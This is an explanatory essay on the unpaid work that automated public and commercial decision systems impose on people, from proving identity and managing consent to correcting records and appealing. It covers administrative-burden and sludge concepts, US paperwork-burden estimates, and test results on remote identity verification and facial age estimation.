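# The unpaid work that digital decision systems demand of citizens and consumers

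## What digital decision systems ask people to do, and how the work is counted

Participatory labour is the unpaid work that people do when a public agency or a company uses software to decide something about them. They prove who they are, report their income or working hours, allow or refuse the use of their data, correct records and contest mistakes. Claimants did much of this work by filling in forms and queuing at counters long before services moved online. The term is only a descriptive label, and researchers mostly treat the subject as administrative burden, sludge, shadow work or contestability (a person's ability to challenge a decision).

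A case from Rotterdam shows that the work can be small and hard to see. A woman whom Rana Kuseyri (2026) calls Indra in *Turning noise into signal* went to a library for help with an online application for a local tax waiver for people on low incomes. She was eligible and the form was complete, but she had not yet paid that month's rent, which was due in a week, so her bank balance was much higher than usual. She worried that the municipality would misread it, so she paid the rent and held the application back for a week. Kuseyri also describes Amir, who lost his job after emergency surgery. The benefit forms required his wife's citizen service number, which she didn't have because she was waiting for an immigration decision that was months away. The authorities advised Amir to apply as a single parent and add her later, although leaving her out might amount to fraud.

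Kuseyri describes what Indra and Amir did as making themselves legible, and compares it with data cleaning, the removal of errors and inconsistencies from a dataset before analysis. Legibility work is arranging one's circumstances and records to fit the categories a system accepts. Two stories from one city's advice desks cannot show how common it is. Indra did the work because she could not tell whether the municipality would object to her balance, and nobody knows whether it would have. No official record would show her work.

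### Four tasks

Most of what people do for digital decision systems falls under four tasks. Verification means proving one's identity or eligibility. Consent management means deciding who may collect and use one's data, recording that choice and keeping it up to date. Data correction means finding an error in a record and getting the record's holder to correct it. Appeal means asking someone with the power to change a decision to review it. Correction and appeal are easy to confuse, but an organisation may correct a record without changing the decision it based on the old one.

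Leyla, a hypothetical home-care worker with irregular hours, applies online for a rent subsidy. She photographs her identity card and her face. The software rejects her twice in poor evening light (a false rejection, because she is who she says she is) and accepts her the next morning. She uploads three payslips. The form can also fetch her bank records with her permission, so she reads two screens about who else will see them, then limits the permission to three months. A week later she finds that a wage database still lists a job she left in March, which makes her income look too high. Only her former employer can correct the entry, so she keeps phoning until somebody does. By then the agency has refused the subsidy. The correction does not reopen her case, so she has thirty days to write an appeal and attach the corrected record, and then she has to wait. If she misses the deadline, she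 goes without a subsidy she qualifies for because she missed a step (a procedural loss).

### Where the ideas come from

Shadow work is the oldest of the terms. *Shadow-Work* (Illich, 1980) used it for the unpaid work that an industrial society demands as a complement to producing goods and services. It includes most housework, shopping, commuting, cramming for exams and "compliance with bureaucrats". Illich distinguished it from subsistence, by which a household provides for itself, and from badly paid employment. People apply for jobs, but society assigns them shadow work, and the wage economy depends on their doing it. The concept draws attention to who gains from unpaid effort, but it is very broad, covering both a commuter's train journey and a benefit claimant's form, and it has no unit of measurement. Illich nevertheless held that the amount of shadow work imposed on a person is a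 better measure of discrimination than bias on the job.

Research on administrative burden is narrower and easier to test. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into three kinds of cost. Learning costs come from finding out that a programme exists, whether one qualifies and how to apply. Compliance costs come from completing forms, supplying documents and answering officials' demands. Psychological costs are the stigma, stress and loss of autonomy that the process brings. Any of the four tasks can impose all three kinds of cost.

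The surveys that Moynihan and colleagues gathered suggest that the less visible burdens can keep people from applying for benefits at all. In one, 43 per cent of people eligible for the Earned Income Tax Credit, an American wage subsidy for low earners, did not know it existed. In another, 27 per cent of people who probably qualified for food stamps but did not receive them said they would not apply. Many of them disliked the idea of depending on the government, or did not want others to see them using the stamps.

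Scholars of red tape use that term only for rules without a legitimate purpose, whereas Moynihan and colleagues expected in that article that burdens would often serve one. They also treated the level of burden as a political choice, and traced how it rose and fell in Wisconsin's Medicaid programme (public health insurance for people on low incomes) under three governors with different philosophies. Herd and Moynihan's later book, also called *Administrative Burden*, covers any setting in which the state regulates private behaviour or structures how people seek public services. The framework also applies fairly easily to companies. Martin, Delaney and Doyle, for example, list switching insurers and returning goods alongside welfare applications.

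The term "sludge" comes from behavioural economics, and its inventors have not settled on one meaning. Richard Thaler introduced it in a 2018 article in *Science*. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier popularised the "nudge", a design that steers people's choices without forbidding any. The University of Leicester (2018) repeats Thaler's example of a company that promises customers their money back but makes claiming it so complex that few do. A University of Chicago page gives another example, from the latest edition of Thaler and Sunstein's book, of a newspaper that takes subscriptions with one click but cancellations only by telephone, during limited hours. In an interview for Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler named two defining characteristics, "friction and bad intentions".

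*Sludge and Ordeals* (Sunstein, 2019) drops the requirement of bad intentions and defines sludge as any friction, good or bad, that people meet when they want to go in one direction or another. Sunstein's paper on auditing sludge confines the word to "excessive or unjustified frictions". If sludge requires bad intentions, Leyla's wage record doesn't count, because nobody meant her harm. If the friction must be unjustified, one has to weigh its burdens against its benefits before calling it sludge. The neutral word friction, meaning effort that a system requires before it will act, avoids both problems.

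The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* describes a study in which Esko and Koulu read all the statements that authorities and others submitted while Finland was drafting a general law on automated decisions in public administration. They found citizens' views conspicuously absent. Respondents mostly wrote from the authorities' standpoint and did not expect citizens to understand the technology. Yet the arrangements relied on citizens to expose the system's faults by complaining when a decision was wrong. Esko and Koulu point out that a person who does not understand how an authority reached a decision can hardly know when to complain about it. The law took effect on 1 May 2023. Varma's *Automated decision-making* summarises it as allowing automated decisions on matters that need no individual consideration.

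Esko and Koulu studied documents, so their finding concerns how lawmakers and officials imagined citizens. Evidence from claimants themselves points the same way. In *Experiencing Social Exclusion and Distrust*, Palukka, Koski and colleagues (2025) describe benefit claimants as "human co-producers" of public information systems, who must supply the data, check the calculations and find the evidence to contest a decision. They argue that this has shifted the burden of proof, the duty to produce evidence in a dispute, towards the citizen. They held seven group discussions with 35 people at a Finnish centre that trains former service users to support others in mental health and substance use rehabilitation. "We are just cases on paper," one participant said. The group was small and came from a single centre, but the remark conveys a psychological burden that counting hours would not measure.

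Leyla's appeal shows how the ideas differ. Illich would have seen it as unpaid work that the agency depends on. Herd and Moynihan would ask what burden the appeal places on her, including the worry, and which politician or official chose to impose it. Thaler would ask whether somebody had made appealing difficult on purpose. Esko and Koulu would also see her appeal as a report of a fault in the wage database, which the agency may never learn about if she gives up.

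### Expected work

Comparing tasks as unlike as a face scan and an appeal takes a common measure. Expected work is

W = p × n × t

where p is the chance that the organisation asks a given person to act, n is the average number of rounds among those it asks, and t is the average number of hours per round. Suppose that an identity check sends 10 per cent of users to an extra step, which takes them 1.2 rounds of half an hour. Then W is 0.1 × 1.2 × 0.5, or 0.06 hours, a little under four minutes per user. Suppose that a benefits agency asks 20 per cent of claimants for further proof, over two rounds of an hour each. Here W is 0.2 × 2 × 1, or 0.4 hours, nearly seven times as much. (These figures, like all those in this sub-section, are invented.) Both results are averages over everybody. In the second case four claimants in five spend no time at all, and the fifth spends two hours.

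Hours are only part of the cost, because some people give up. Let q be the chance that a person with a valid claim, once asked, abandons the process or misses a step, and let L be what that person then loses. The expected loss is p × q × L. With a price v on an hour of time, the whole expected cost becomes

C = v × W + p × q × L

With v at $20, the round figure Sunstein uses for illustration, the identity check costs an average user $1.20 in time. If 5 per cent of those sent to the extra identity step give up, and each loses $100, it also costs an average user $0.50 in expected loss. The agency's request costs an average claimant $8 in time, plus $60 in expected loss if a quarter of those asked for further proof give up and each loses $1,200 in benefits. The agency's request therefore takes about seven times as many hours as the identity check but costs forty times as much. L belongs in the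 sum only for people with valid claims, because a check that leads an ineligible applicant to give up has arguably worked as intended.

The formula also shows how counting hours alone can mislead. If half of the claimants who were asked for further proof stopped after the first round, n would fall from 2 to 1.5 and W from 0.4 to 0.3 hours. The measured burden would fall by a quarter only because people had given up sooner.

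### How governments count the hours

The United States has the most developed official count of this work. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, a federal agency that wants to ask ten or more people the same questions must first estimate the burden and then get approval from the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, a unit of the White House budget office. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Burden and the Paperwork Reduction Act* (2024), agencies multiply the number of respondents by the number of responses each gives in a year and by the average hours per response. They base the hours largely on historical data, other existing data and research, or on professional judgment where they have none of these. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2018 that the public seldom commented on these estimates,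 that agencies were unlikely to consult people beyond the required notices, and that some published figures contained errors.

The Office of Management and Budget adds up the estimates every year, most recently for fiscal 2023 in *Tackling the Time Tax* (2024).

| Period | Billion hours | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 9.78 | Sunstein |
| Fiscal 2021 | 9.97 | Congressional Research Service's *The Paperwork Reduction Act and Federal Collections of Information* |
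| Fiscal 2022 | 10.34 | Congressional Research Service |
| Fiscal 2023 | 10.5 | Competitive Enterprise Institute's *From cuts to costs* |
| Running total, 2024 | over 12.1 | American Action Forum's *Biden's Paperwork Burden Report Shows Need for Structural Reform* |

The totals are a poor guide to what benefit claimants experience. The Treasury, chiefly its tax service, accounted for about three quarters of the hours in 2015, and the count includes businesses as well as individuals. Year-to-year changes are not much better as a guide. The total rose by some 370 million hours between fiscal 2021 and 2022, of which the Congressional Research Service attributes 78 million to new statutes. Totals also change when agencies revise old estimates or approvals lapse, and Sunstein notes that a large drop in 2010 came mainly from such revisions.

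The legal definition of burden is fairly wide and includes reading instructions and searching for data. Moynihan explains in *Transforming the Paperwork Reduction Act to tackle administrative burden* that, in practice, the estimates left out the time people spend collecting documents, along with learning and psychological costs. In April 2022 the budget office tried to change this with *Improving Access to Public Benefits Programs Through the Paperwork Reduction Act* (Young and Mancini, 2022), which told agencies to describe the whole experience: tracking down records, travelling to offices, waiting to speak to staff, working out whether the rules apply, and the stress involved. It also suggested asking applicants directly. An agency that wants to put standard questions about burden to ten or more people needs approval under the Act for that too, although Young and Mancini pointed to a faster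 procedure and to listening sessions that generally require no approval.

Three years later the change was incomplete. GAO's *Administrative Burden* (2025) examined 51 large requests concerning federal benefits and found that the budget office's instructions for the paperwork still did not direct agencies to discuss learning or psychological costs. GAO also repeated an estimate that eligible Americans leave more than $140 billion in federal benefits unclaimed each year, partly because of administrative burdens. The estimate does not specify how much of the total is due to those burdens. The unclaimed money belongs to the second half of the cost formula, but multiplying responses by hours leaves it out, because someone who abandons a form halfway has sent no response.

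European governments have often used the standard cost model, which was developed in the Netherlands to measure what regulation costs businesses. An analyst breaks a rule into the pieces of information it requires, and each piece into activities such as finding a figure or filling in a field. The cost of an activity is the time it takes multiplied by a wage rate, and the analyst multiplies that by the number of firms and how many times a year each one does it. The model assumes a "normally efficient" business. That may be reasonable for a firm with a bookkeeper, but if analysts assumed the same of citizens, they would leave failed attempts out of the count.

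Sludge audits are the newest of these methods and the least standardised. Sunstein proposes that public and private institutions regularly list the burdens their own procedures impose, including frustration and humiliation, and decide which to reduce. *Sludge and transaction costs* (2021) adds that auditors could borrow techniques from economists who study transaction costs, the effort and expense of making an exchange. An audit can in principle record a person's failed attempts and long waits, but the institution usually chooses what to audit.

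### Why organisations ask for the work

Almost every spending programme has to collect some information to function, as the Niskanen Center's *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act* observes, and there are often good reasons to ask people for it directly. Sunstein, who ran the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs under President Obama, sets out these reasons, though he wants far less sludge.

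Requiring people to prove that they are eligible for a benefit reduces fraud and error, but it also turns away some eligible people. In Sunstein's example, automatic enrolment brings a benefit to 200,000 eligible people and 200,001 ineligible ones. Some would accept that if the ineligible group were nearly as poor as the eligible one, while others would call it a serious wrong to taxpayers, and the numbers alone cannot settle the disagreement. The problem arises in practice with the Earned Income Tax Credit, which requires little more than an ordinary tax return. About 80 per cent of eligible people receive it, a high rate for an anti-poverty programme, but research that Sunstein cites found that between 43 and 50 per cent of the returns claiming it were incorrect, mostly in the claimant's favour. An incorrect return need not be fraudulent to result in a wrong payment.

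For free school meals, American states verify eligibility automatically by data matching, the comparison of records held in different databases. They compare school enrolment lists with food-stamp files and certify the matching children. This spares families an application, yet few ineligible children seem to get through. It works because the food-stamp programme has already established what the school needs to know. Data matching is less suited to the tax credit, because eligibility depends partly on which household a child lives in, and tax records capture that badly.

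Privacy is another reason for some of this work. An organisation that doesn't ask people for information about themselves must get it some other way, and they may object to that more than to filling in a form. In the United States, a 1988 statute puts procedural requirements on certain kinds of data matching between agencies, which protects people's records but also makes it harder to spare them paperwork. Security questions take effort to answer, and they keep strangers out of online accounts. Personal choice also requires some effort, since users would have no say if a company assumed their consent to save them clicks. Economists add that requiring effort can screen applicants so that benefits go to those who want them most, though Sunstein considers sludge a crude way to do this.

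Overall, Sunstein judges these defences to be usually more attractive in principle than in practice. He thinks officials should have to justify asking for information they already hold, or demanding quarterly reports where annual ones would do. That seems right, but reusing data saves work only where the data are correct. Automatic verification would have spared Leyla the payslips, but it would also have brought in the wage record that still showed the job she left in March, so she would still have had to telephone her old employer.

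## Proving identity and age with a phone camera

Leyla had to prove her identity before she could tell the agency anything about her income. An official at a counter used to check this by comparing her face with the photo on her identity card. With remote identity proofing, she photographs the card and herself with her phone, and software decides whether the card is genuine and whether her selfie matches the portrait on it. Public agencies, banks and social media companies all use such checks. In the United States, the private company ID.me ran them for many state unemployment offices during the pandemic. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's buying and technology, runs a public service called Login.gov.

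### From the card to the record

The applicant usually starts by photographing the front and back of a driving licence or identity card. Software checks that the picture is legible, reads the text and looks for signs of forgery. Glare, a worn card, an expired date or an unfamiliar layout can lead to a false rejection. A second photograph in better light may remove the glare, but an applicant with an expired licence has to renew it, usually for a fee, before starting again.

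The next step is a selfie. In many apps, the software takes the picture automatically once it detects a face that is centred and large enough. People whose hands shake or who cannot see the frame on the screen may never get a picture taken unless somebody holds the phone for them.

The software then checks that the camera is pointing at a living person and not at a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. Engineers call this presentation attack detection, and most companies call it a liveness test. Passive tests examine the selfie itself, while active ones require the applicant to blink or turn their head. Either kind can reject a genuine face as fake. An explanation precise enough to help the applicant would also help an impostor, so people often have to guess what went wrong and try again in a brighter room, without their glasses or on a borrowed phone.

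If the selfie passes, the software scores how similar the face is to the portrait on the card and accepts anyone whose score is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors, but also more genuine applicants. Someone whose portrait is ten years old may still be rejected after every retake the app allows, and may then need a new card or a human reviewer.

In the record check, the organisation compares the applicant's name, date of birth, address or identity number with what a government department, a credit bureau or a telephone company holds. People can fail this data matching if they have just moved, have almost no credit history, have a telephone contract in a relative's name or have a credit file that contains somebody else's details. Better photographs don't help, because the check doesn't use the camera. The applicant has to find out which record doesn't match and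 persuade its holder to change it, as Leyla did with her old employer, or ask for another way to prove who they are.

### The GSA study

GSA set out to measure how often genuine people fail the photographic part of this process, and whether some groups fail more than others. It bought 11 identity-checking products and tested the five that suited its timetable and software. Between August 2023 and April 2024, it recruited volunteers through community groups, social media and survey panels. GSA's *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants* explains that the target of 4,000 allowed the study to represent five racial and ethnic groups equally.

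*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who completed every check, using invented names for the products. Participants photographed their identity cards and faces with their own phones, outside any laboratory, once for each product and in random order. None of them learned whether they had passed. The researchers reviewed each transaction by hand to exclude fraudulent ones, so a rejection was almost certainly a mistake.

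| Product | Average false negative rate | Margin, in percentage points | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None reported |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander participants (rejected less often) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black participants, and those with the darkest skin tones (rejected more often) |
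| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None reported |

The most accurate product still rejected about one genuine person in ten, and the least accurate rejected more than half. Fatima and colleagues defend the first figure on the grounds that travelling to an office is less convenient, and that asking only for a name, birth date and social security number makes fraud easier.

The researchers called a product inequitable if any group's false negative rate was more than a set margin above or below the product's average. They grouped participants by age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone, which participants chose from a printed ten-shade scale. To set the margin, the researchers drew 1,000 random samples from their participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. For each sample, they noted the largest gap between any group's rate in that sample and its rate in the full study. They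 made the margin wide enough to cover nearly all of these gaps, so a product that treated every group alike would seldom be called inequitable by chance.

The margin is a sensible guard against false accusations of bias, but it means a product can be called "equitable" despite differences between groups. The smaller the group, the wider the margin. Badger could have rejected 22 per cent of some group, about one and a half times its average, and still have passed. Only 576 participants chose the four darkest shades, and on three products besides Dingo their false negative rate came close to the upper limit without crossing it. A larger study might have found more disparities. A product can also stay within its margin for every group while failing most of the people in each, as Hedgehog did.

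*Position* (2026), a paper on whether age estimation counts as biometric processing, reports that current US federal guidelines, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), require face comparison to reject fewer than 5 per cent of genuine users. They also require that no group's error rate be more than 25 per cent worse than the overall rate. This second rule would set a ceiling of about 13 per cent for any group if it applied to Marmot's average of 10.5 per cent. The study's own margin allowed 15 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the federal rule concerns the face comparison and the study measured everything from the camera onwards.

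The study probably understates the problem because it left out people who gave up before finishing all five products. Fatima and colleagues suggest that those people may have been less comfortable with the technology. Everyone in the study also owned a suitable phone and an identity card. The published analysis does not separate the steps, so it does not show whether Hedgehog was bad at reading cards or at recognising faces. GSA planned to examine that, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections.

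### What later tests found

The products in the GSA study are now more than two years old. The Department of Homeland Security has since tested newer ones at a laboratory in Maryland, in its Remote Identity Validation Rally, which ran from July 2025 to January 2026. The department tested each part of an identity check separately, and for each measure it set a minimum, called a threshold, and a stricter goal.

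Comparing faces produced the best results. The test had 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. *Only Vendor to Meet All Goals, Including Resistance to Look-Alike Fraud*, a page by Paravision, one of the successful companies, says the threshold allowed a product to reject 5 per cent of genuine users and the goal 1 per cent. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten of the 16 products met every threshold and five met every goal. The best did far better than the GSA figures might suggest, but three others rejected more than half of genuine users. Some failed before comparing any faces because they did not crop the portrait out of the picture of the card.

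Document checks had the worst results. Of seven products, four rejected too many genuine cards and five accepted too many forgeries, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine cards yet accepted over 10 per cent of the fakes. The product with the fewest false rejections, 0.6 per cent, accepted 13.8 per cent of the fakes. The genuine cards came from only two states, Maryland and California, so an applicant with a less common card might do even worse.

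Liveness tests fell in between. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that eight of 12 passive products met the threshold for accepting genuine users, but only one of the 12 met the threshold for catching attacks. Two of six active products met the threshold for genuine users. Active tests also take applicants longer. One active product that met every threshold took 23 seconds on average, while the best passive product took 2.3 seconds.

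An applicant has to pass every step, so small failure rates add up. If failures at each step are unrelated, three steps that each accept 95 per cent of genuine users will together accept about 86 per cent, which is almost exactly the rate for the median product in the GSA study. Homeland Security did a similar calculation with real components from an earlier round of tests, combining liveness, face and document products in 3,024 ways. The median combination accepted only 46 per cent of genuine users, and fewer than 1 per cent of the combinations met the targets for both security and ease of use. These figures come from SAIC's *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026). SAIC runs the test laboratory and sells testing services, so it has a reason to stress how bad untested systems can be. Most of the combinations may also never have been sold. But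 an agency that relies on brochures to choose its components has no guarantee of doing better than the median.

Based on the earlier round, Homeland Security recommended choosing document-checking systems with error rates below 10 per cent, and Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that this limit was carried into the NIST guidelines. An agency could follow the recommendation and still reject nearly one in ten genuine cards on the first attempt.

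### Trying again

A false rejection matters much less if the applicant can try again. If each attempt were independent of the last, a good product that allowed three attempts would wrongly reject almost nobody. With Marmot's false rejection rate of 10.5 per cent, the chance of failing three times in a row would be 0.105 × 0.105 × 0.105, or about 0.1 per cent. With Hedgehog's rate of 53.1 per cent, it would be 15 per cent.

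Repeated attempts are not independent, because the same person usually tries again with the same card, phone and lamp. Suppose that 8 per cent of applicants have a card the software cannot read and so fail every time, while the other 92 per cent have a 2.7 per cent chance of failing each attempt. The average failure rate on the first attempt is about 10.5 per cent, but 8 per cent of applicants fail three times in a row. That is roughly seventy times as many as if every applicant had an independent 10.5 per cent chance of failing each attempt. A published average cannot distinguish between these two cases. The GSA study could not either, because each person tried each product only once.

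There is good evidence that failures cluster. In *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) tested nine commercial passive liveness products with 634 paid volunteers in September 2024. The volunteers used an Apple iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half of them did two sessions guided by a member of staff, one in office lighting and one in near darkness. All of them did a session in which an app took the picture automatically, with nobody helping.

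The companies had set their products to reject about 1 per cent of genuine users. In office lighting, seven of the nine products rejected less than 3 per cent on all three phones. Four did so when the app took the picture automatically, and only one did so in low light. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that a typical product that wrongly rejects 1.4 per cent of users in office lighting would reject 2.8 per cent with automatic capture and 5.4 per cent in low light.

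The phone mattered nearly as much as the choice of product. One product rejected nobody in office lighting, but in low light it rejected 66 per cent of people using the iPhone, 38 per cent of those using the Pixel and 4 per cent of those using the Galaxy. Someone at home in the evening with the wrong phone could fail repeatedly without knowing that a neighbour's phone would probably work. Leyla's two rejections in the evening and her success the next morning fit this pattern, and she was lucky to have thought of waiting for daylight. Howard and colleagues warn that an organisation with a fragile product may loosen its checks to stop customers complaining, and then catch fewer impostors even in good light.

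Applicants can fix only some of these problems themselves. They can improve the lighting for free, and they may easily be able to borrow a second phone, though that means handling identity documents on somebody else's device. Retrying will not help if the card is damaged or the record is outdated, so whether those applicants get through depends on the fallback route.

### After the rejection

In 2020 and 2021, people claiming state unemployment benefits who could not pass ID.me's automated check had to join a video call with its staff and show their documents to the camera. A great many people needed this fallback at once, and two committees of the House of Representatives reported in 2022 that average waits for these calls had exceeded four hours in 14 states at one point in 2021. Claimants had to stay near a charged phone with a working connection throughout, and many states paid them nothing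 until the check was complete.

On average, the video queue can easily take more of applicants' time than the rest of the process. If 8 per cent of applicants end up in it, as in the invented example, and each waits four hours, the queue adds an average of about 19 minutes per applicant, while taking the photographs adds only a few. The wait also delays payment, which may mean unpaid rent for someone who has just lost a job.

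These checks were introduced because of fraud. GAO estimated that between $100 billion and $135 billion of the unemployment benefits paid during the pandemic was fraudulent. Criminals filed many claims in the names of people who knew nothing about them, and comparing a face with a photo ID is meant to stop this. But a check can also flag many honest people. At the end of 2020, California stopped payments on about 1.1 million claims that a contractor's screening had marked as suspicious, and told the claimants to prove their identity. The state's Legislative Analyst later reported that about 600,000 of the claims were legitimate. Some of the remaining claims may also have come from genuine claimants who gave up, which would be a procedural loss.

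The same conflict arose over Social Security, the federal scheme for pensions and disability benefits. In March 2025 the agency announced that people could no longer prove their identity by telephone when claiming benefits or changing their bank details. They would have to use an online account, which requires ID.me or Login.gov, or visit an office. An internal memo forecast 75,000 to 85,000 additional office visits a week. After protests, the agency kept taking claims by telephone. It screened them for fraud and required an office visit only from people it flagged. In May the technology news site Nextgov/FCW reported that the screening had found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 telephone claims and had slowed the processing of retirement claims by about a quarter.

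The two programmes seem to need different levels of checking. There was a strong case for strict identity checks in unemployment insurance in 2020, when organised groups were filing false claims on a huge scale. The case for making retired people travel to an office was much weaker, because telephone screening found so little fraud. The screening may have missed or deterred some fraud, but it caught only two claims, and the delay affected far more people.

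### People whose papers disagree

An applicant's card may match their face but not their other records. A woman who takes her husband's surname may have a new driving licence and an old Social Security record, or the reverse. Both are genuine, but software that compares them finds two different names. She has to update her records one by one, often in a fixed order, because a licensing office may check her Social Security record first. Until she finishes, each organisation that checks her identity may see a different mixture of old and new names.

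Transgender people can face several mismatches at once. Their card may carry a former name, a gender marker that does not fit their appearance, and a portrait from before they transitioned. Changing the name often requires a court order, which adds a fee and a wait, and a new portrait requires a new card. Of the nearly 28,000 people who answered the 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, only 11 per cent had the name and gender they preferred on all their identity documents, and 68 per cent had no document showing both. The figures are old and the sample was not random, but they suggest that a mismatch was normal for this group.

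Applicants cannot correct some mismatches. In January 2025 the State Department stopped issuing passports with a gender marker other than the holder's sex at birth, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court let it apply the policy while a legal challenge continued. A person can therefore hold a valid driving licence and a valid passport that contradict each other. Not every identity check compares gender markers. Where one does, the applicant can only choose which document to show or ask to speak to a person, which may mean explaining their medical history to a stranger on a video call. Moynihan and colleagues would count this among the psychological costs. A false negative rate broken down by female and male doesn't measure this burden. Fatima and colleagues included "Other" as a gender option, but too few people chose it for them to analyse.

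People with no accepted document do not appear in the error rates, since they have nothing to photograph. They include older people who have given up driving, people who lost their papers along with their homes, and migrants waiting for a decision, like Amir's wife in Rotterdam. Getting a document is often circular, because offices that issue identity cards usually require proof of identity. The NIST guidelines allow a trained official to weigh unusual evidence, or another person to vouch for the applicant. Both options depend on staff, which organisations hoped to save on by using software.

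### Guessing an age from a face

Age checks initially require less of people than identity checks. Since July 2025, the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act has required pornography sites to use "highly effective" age checks. The regulator, Ofcom, accepts methods including photo identification, credit cards, confirmation from a bank or mobile network, and facial age estimation. Checks may soon reach far more adults. CaraComp's *Age Verification* (2026), a post by a company that sells face recognition, reports that in October 2026 Ofcom set out four possible checks for social media. Since December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. It has since doubled the maximum fine to A$99 million, according to CaraComp's *Age Verification Laws* (2026).

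*Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) defines the technique as predicting a person's age from a photograph or video frame without trying to identify them. Developers train the software on many faces of known age. It then estimates the age of a new face, and the site compares that estimate with an age limit. The person doesn't need to give a name or show a document, and the site doesn't have to keep the picture.

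Software that estimates age from a photograph of a face is often wrong by a few years. NIST has been testing such software on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), a report that NIST keeps updating, gives the best average error on the visa photographs as 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014. A site that wants to exclude people under 18 therefore sets a higher "challenge age", such as 25, and sends everyone the software estimates to be younger to another check. British shops use the same rule when they sell alcohol.

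The August 2025 update of the report shows the trade-off for each product. The table below uses the figures for one of the more accurate products, made by Idemia. The second column covers ages 13 to 17, with younger ages counting for less. The third covers ages 18 to 71, with every age counting equally. The last column is simple arithmetic. With a challenge age of 25, software that never made a mistake would still stop everyone from 18 to 24, or seven of the 54 ages.

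| Challenge age | Under-18s who pass | Adults sent to another check | Adults whom a perfect estimator would send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2.4% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 25 | 0.4% | 13.0% | 13.0% |
| 28 | 0.1% | 19.0% | 18.5% |
| 31 | 0.0% | 25.0% | 24.1% |

The extra work for adults thus comes almost entirely from the safety margin rather than from Idemia's mistakes in applying it. The margin exists because the software makes mistakes, though, so more accurate estimates would still reduce the work by allowing a lower challenge age. The burden falls mostly on the youngest adults. With a challenge age of 25, about 96 per cent of 18-year-olds and 87 per cent of 20-year-olds would have to prove their age another way. For them the face scan is mostly an extra step before the real check, while for a person of 50 it is usually the only step. A worse product can look more convenient. One from the Chinese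 company Hangzhuo AIlu sent only 4.8 per cent of adults to another check, but let 29 per cent of under-18s through.

Errors also vary by sex and origin. NIST uses region of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Its *innovatrics_003* (2026), a report card on one product, lists the countries in each region, including Nigeria and Ghana in West Africa and Ethiopia and Kenya in East Africa. Most products overestimate the ages of girls more often than those of boys. Idemia's product judged about 4 per cent of 17-year-old girls from East Africa to be 25 or older, but only 0.3 per cent of those from Eastern Europe. For boys the figures were about 1 per cent and zero. These mistakes let girls into places the law is meant to keep them out of, but do not lock adults out.

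Newer results are somewhat better. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in February 2026 a product from the company ROC had the lowest average errors so far for several groups: 2.5 years for South Asian women and West African men, and 2.9 for West African women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that by May the gaps between groups were narrowing among the newest entries. One of these, from the company Entrust, wrongly placed 6.0 per cent of women and 12.8 per cent of men below the required age, the lowest and second-lowest such rates in the tests to date. If the software tends to give women higher age estimates than men, one would expect this pattern, and also that more girls would get in and more men would have to prove their age.

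All these figures come from stored photographs, most taken by officials with standard equipment. Hanaoka and colleagues found that products generally did worse on webcam pictures from border crossings, where heads were often turned and the contrast was lower. A selfie taken in a bedroom may be closer to those webcam pictures. But the tests allowed no retries, and a real user can usually move to better light and try again.

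Average errors of two or three years are a bigger problem for Australia's age limit of 16, because they are too large to separate a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. A challenge age well above 16 would send many 16- and 17-year-olds to another check, and they are less likely than adults to have a driving licence or a credit card. Australian law also forbids platforms from making government identification the only option. This protects people without it but leaves platforms fewer reliable ways to confirm a user's age when the estimate is in doubt.

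### What a wrongly blocked adult has to do

CaraComp's *Age Verification Failures* (2026) explains that an adult whom the software mistakes for a child is usually offered the option of showing an identity document. A check that didn't ask for a name then becomes the identity check described above, which also wrongly rejects some people. If 13 per cent of adults had to show a document, and the document check failed 10.5 per cent of them, about 1.4 per cent of all adults would fail both checks on the first attempt. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from unrelated tests. In Britain, adults may instead be able to use a credit card or mobile phone account, if the site accepts them. People without these alternatives have to submit an identity document or go without the site.

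Some adults who could pass an age check will refuse to take it. Handing a passport to a pornography site creates a risk of exposure that a face scan mostly avoids, and a leak could do more harm than losing access. Losing a social media account is usually less serious than losing unemployment benefit, but not for someone who uses the account to run a business or keep in touch with family abroad.

The work demanded of adults has to be weighed against the protection of children, which is the purpose of the laws. The old method, self-declaration, asked users to state their date of birth and stopped hardly any child who was willing to lie. A face check that passes 0.4 per cent of under-18s is much better, if children take the check honestly. The NIST tests did not include disguises or make-up, and no face test can catch a child who has an older brother sit in front of the camera or who uses software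 to appear to be in another country. CaraComp reports that failures of the Australian checks are heading to court. So although the error rates are a fair guide to the work adults must do, they probably overstate how many children the checks keep out.

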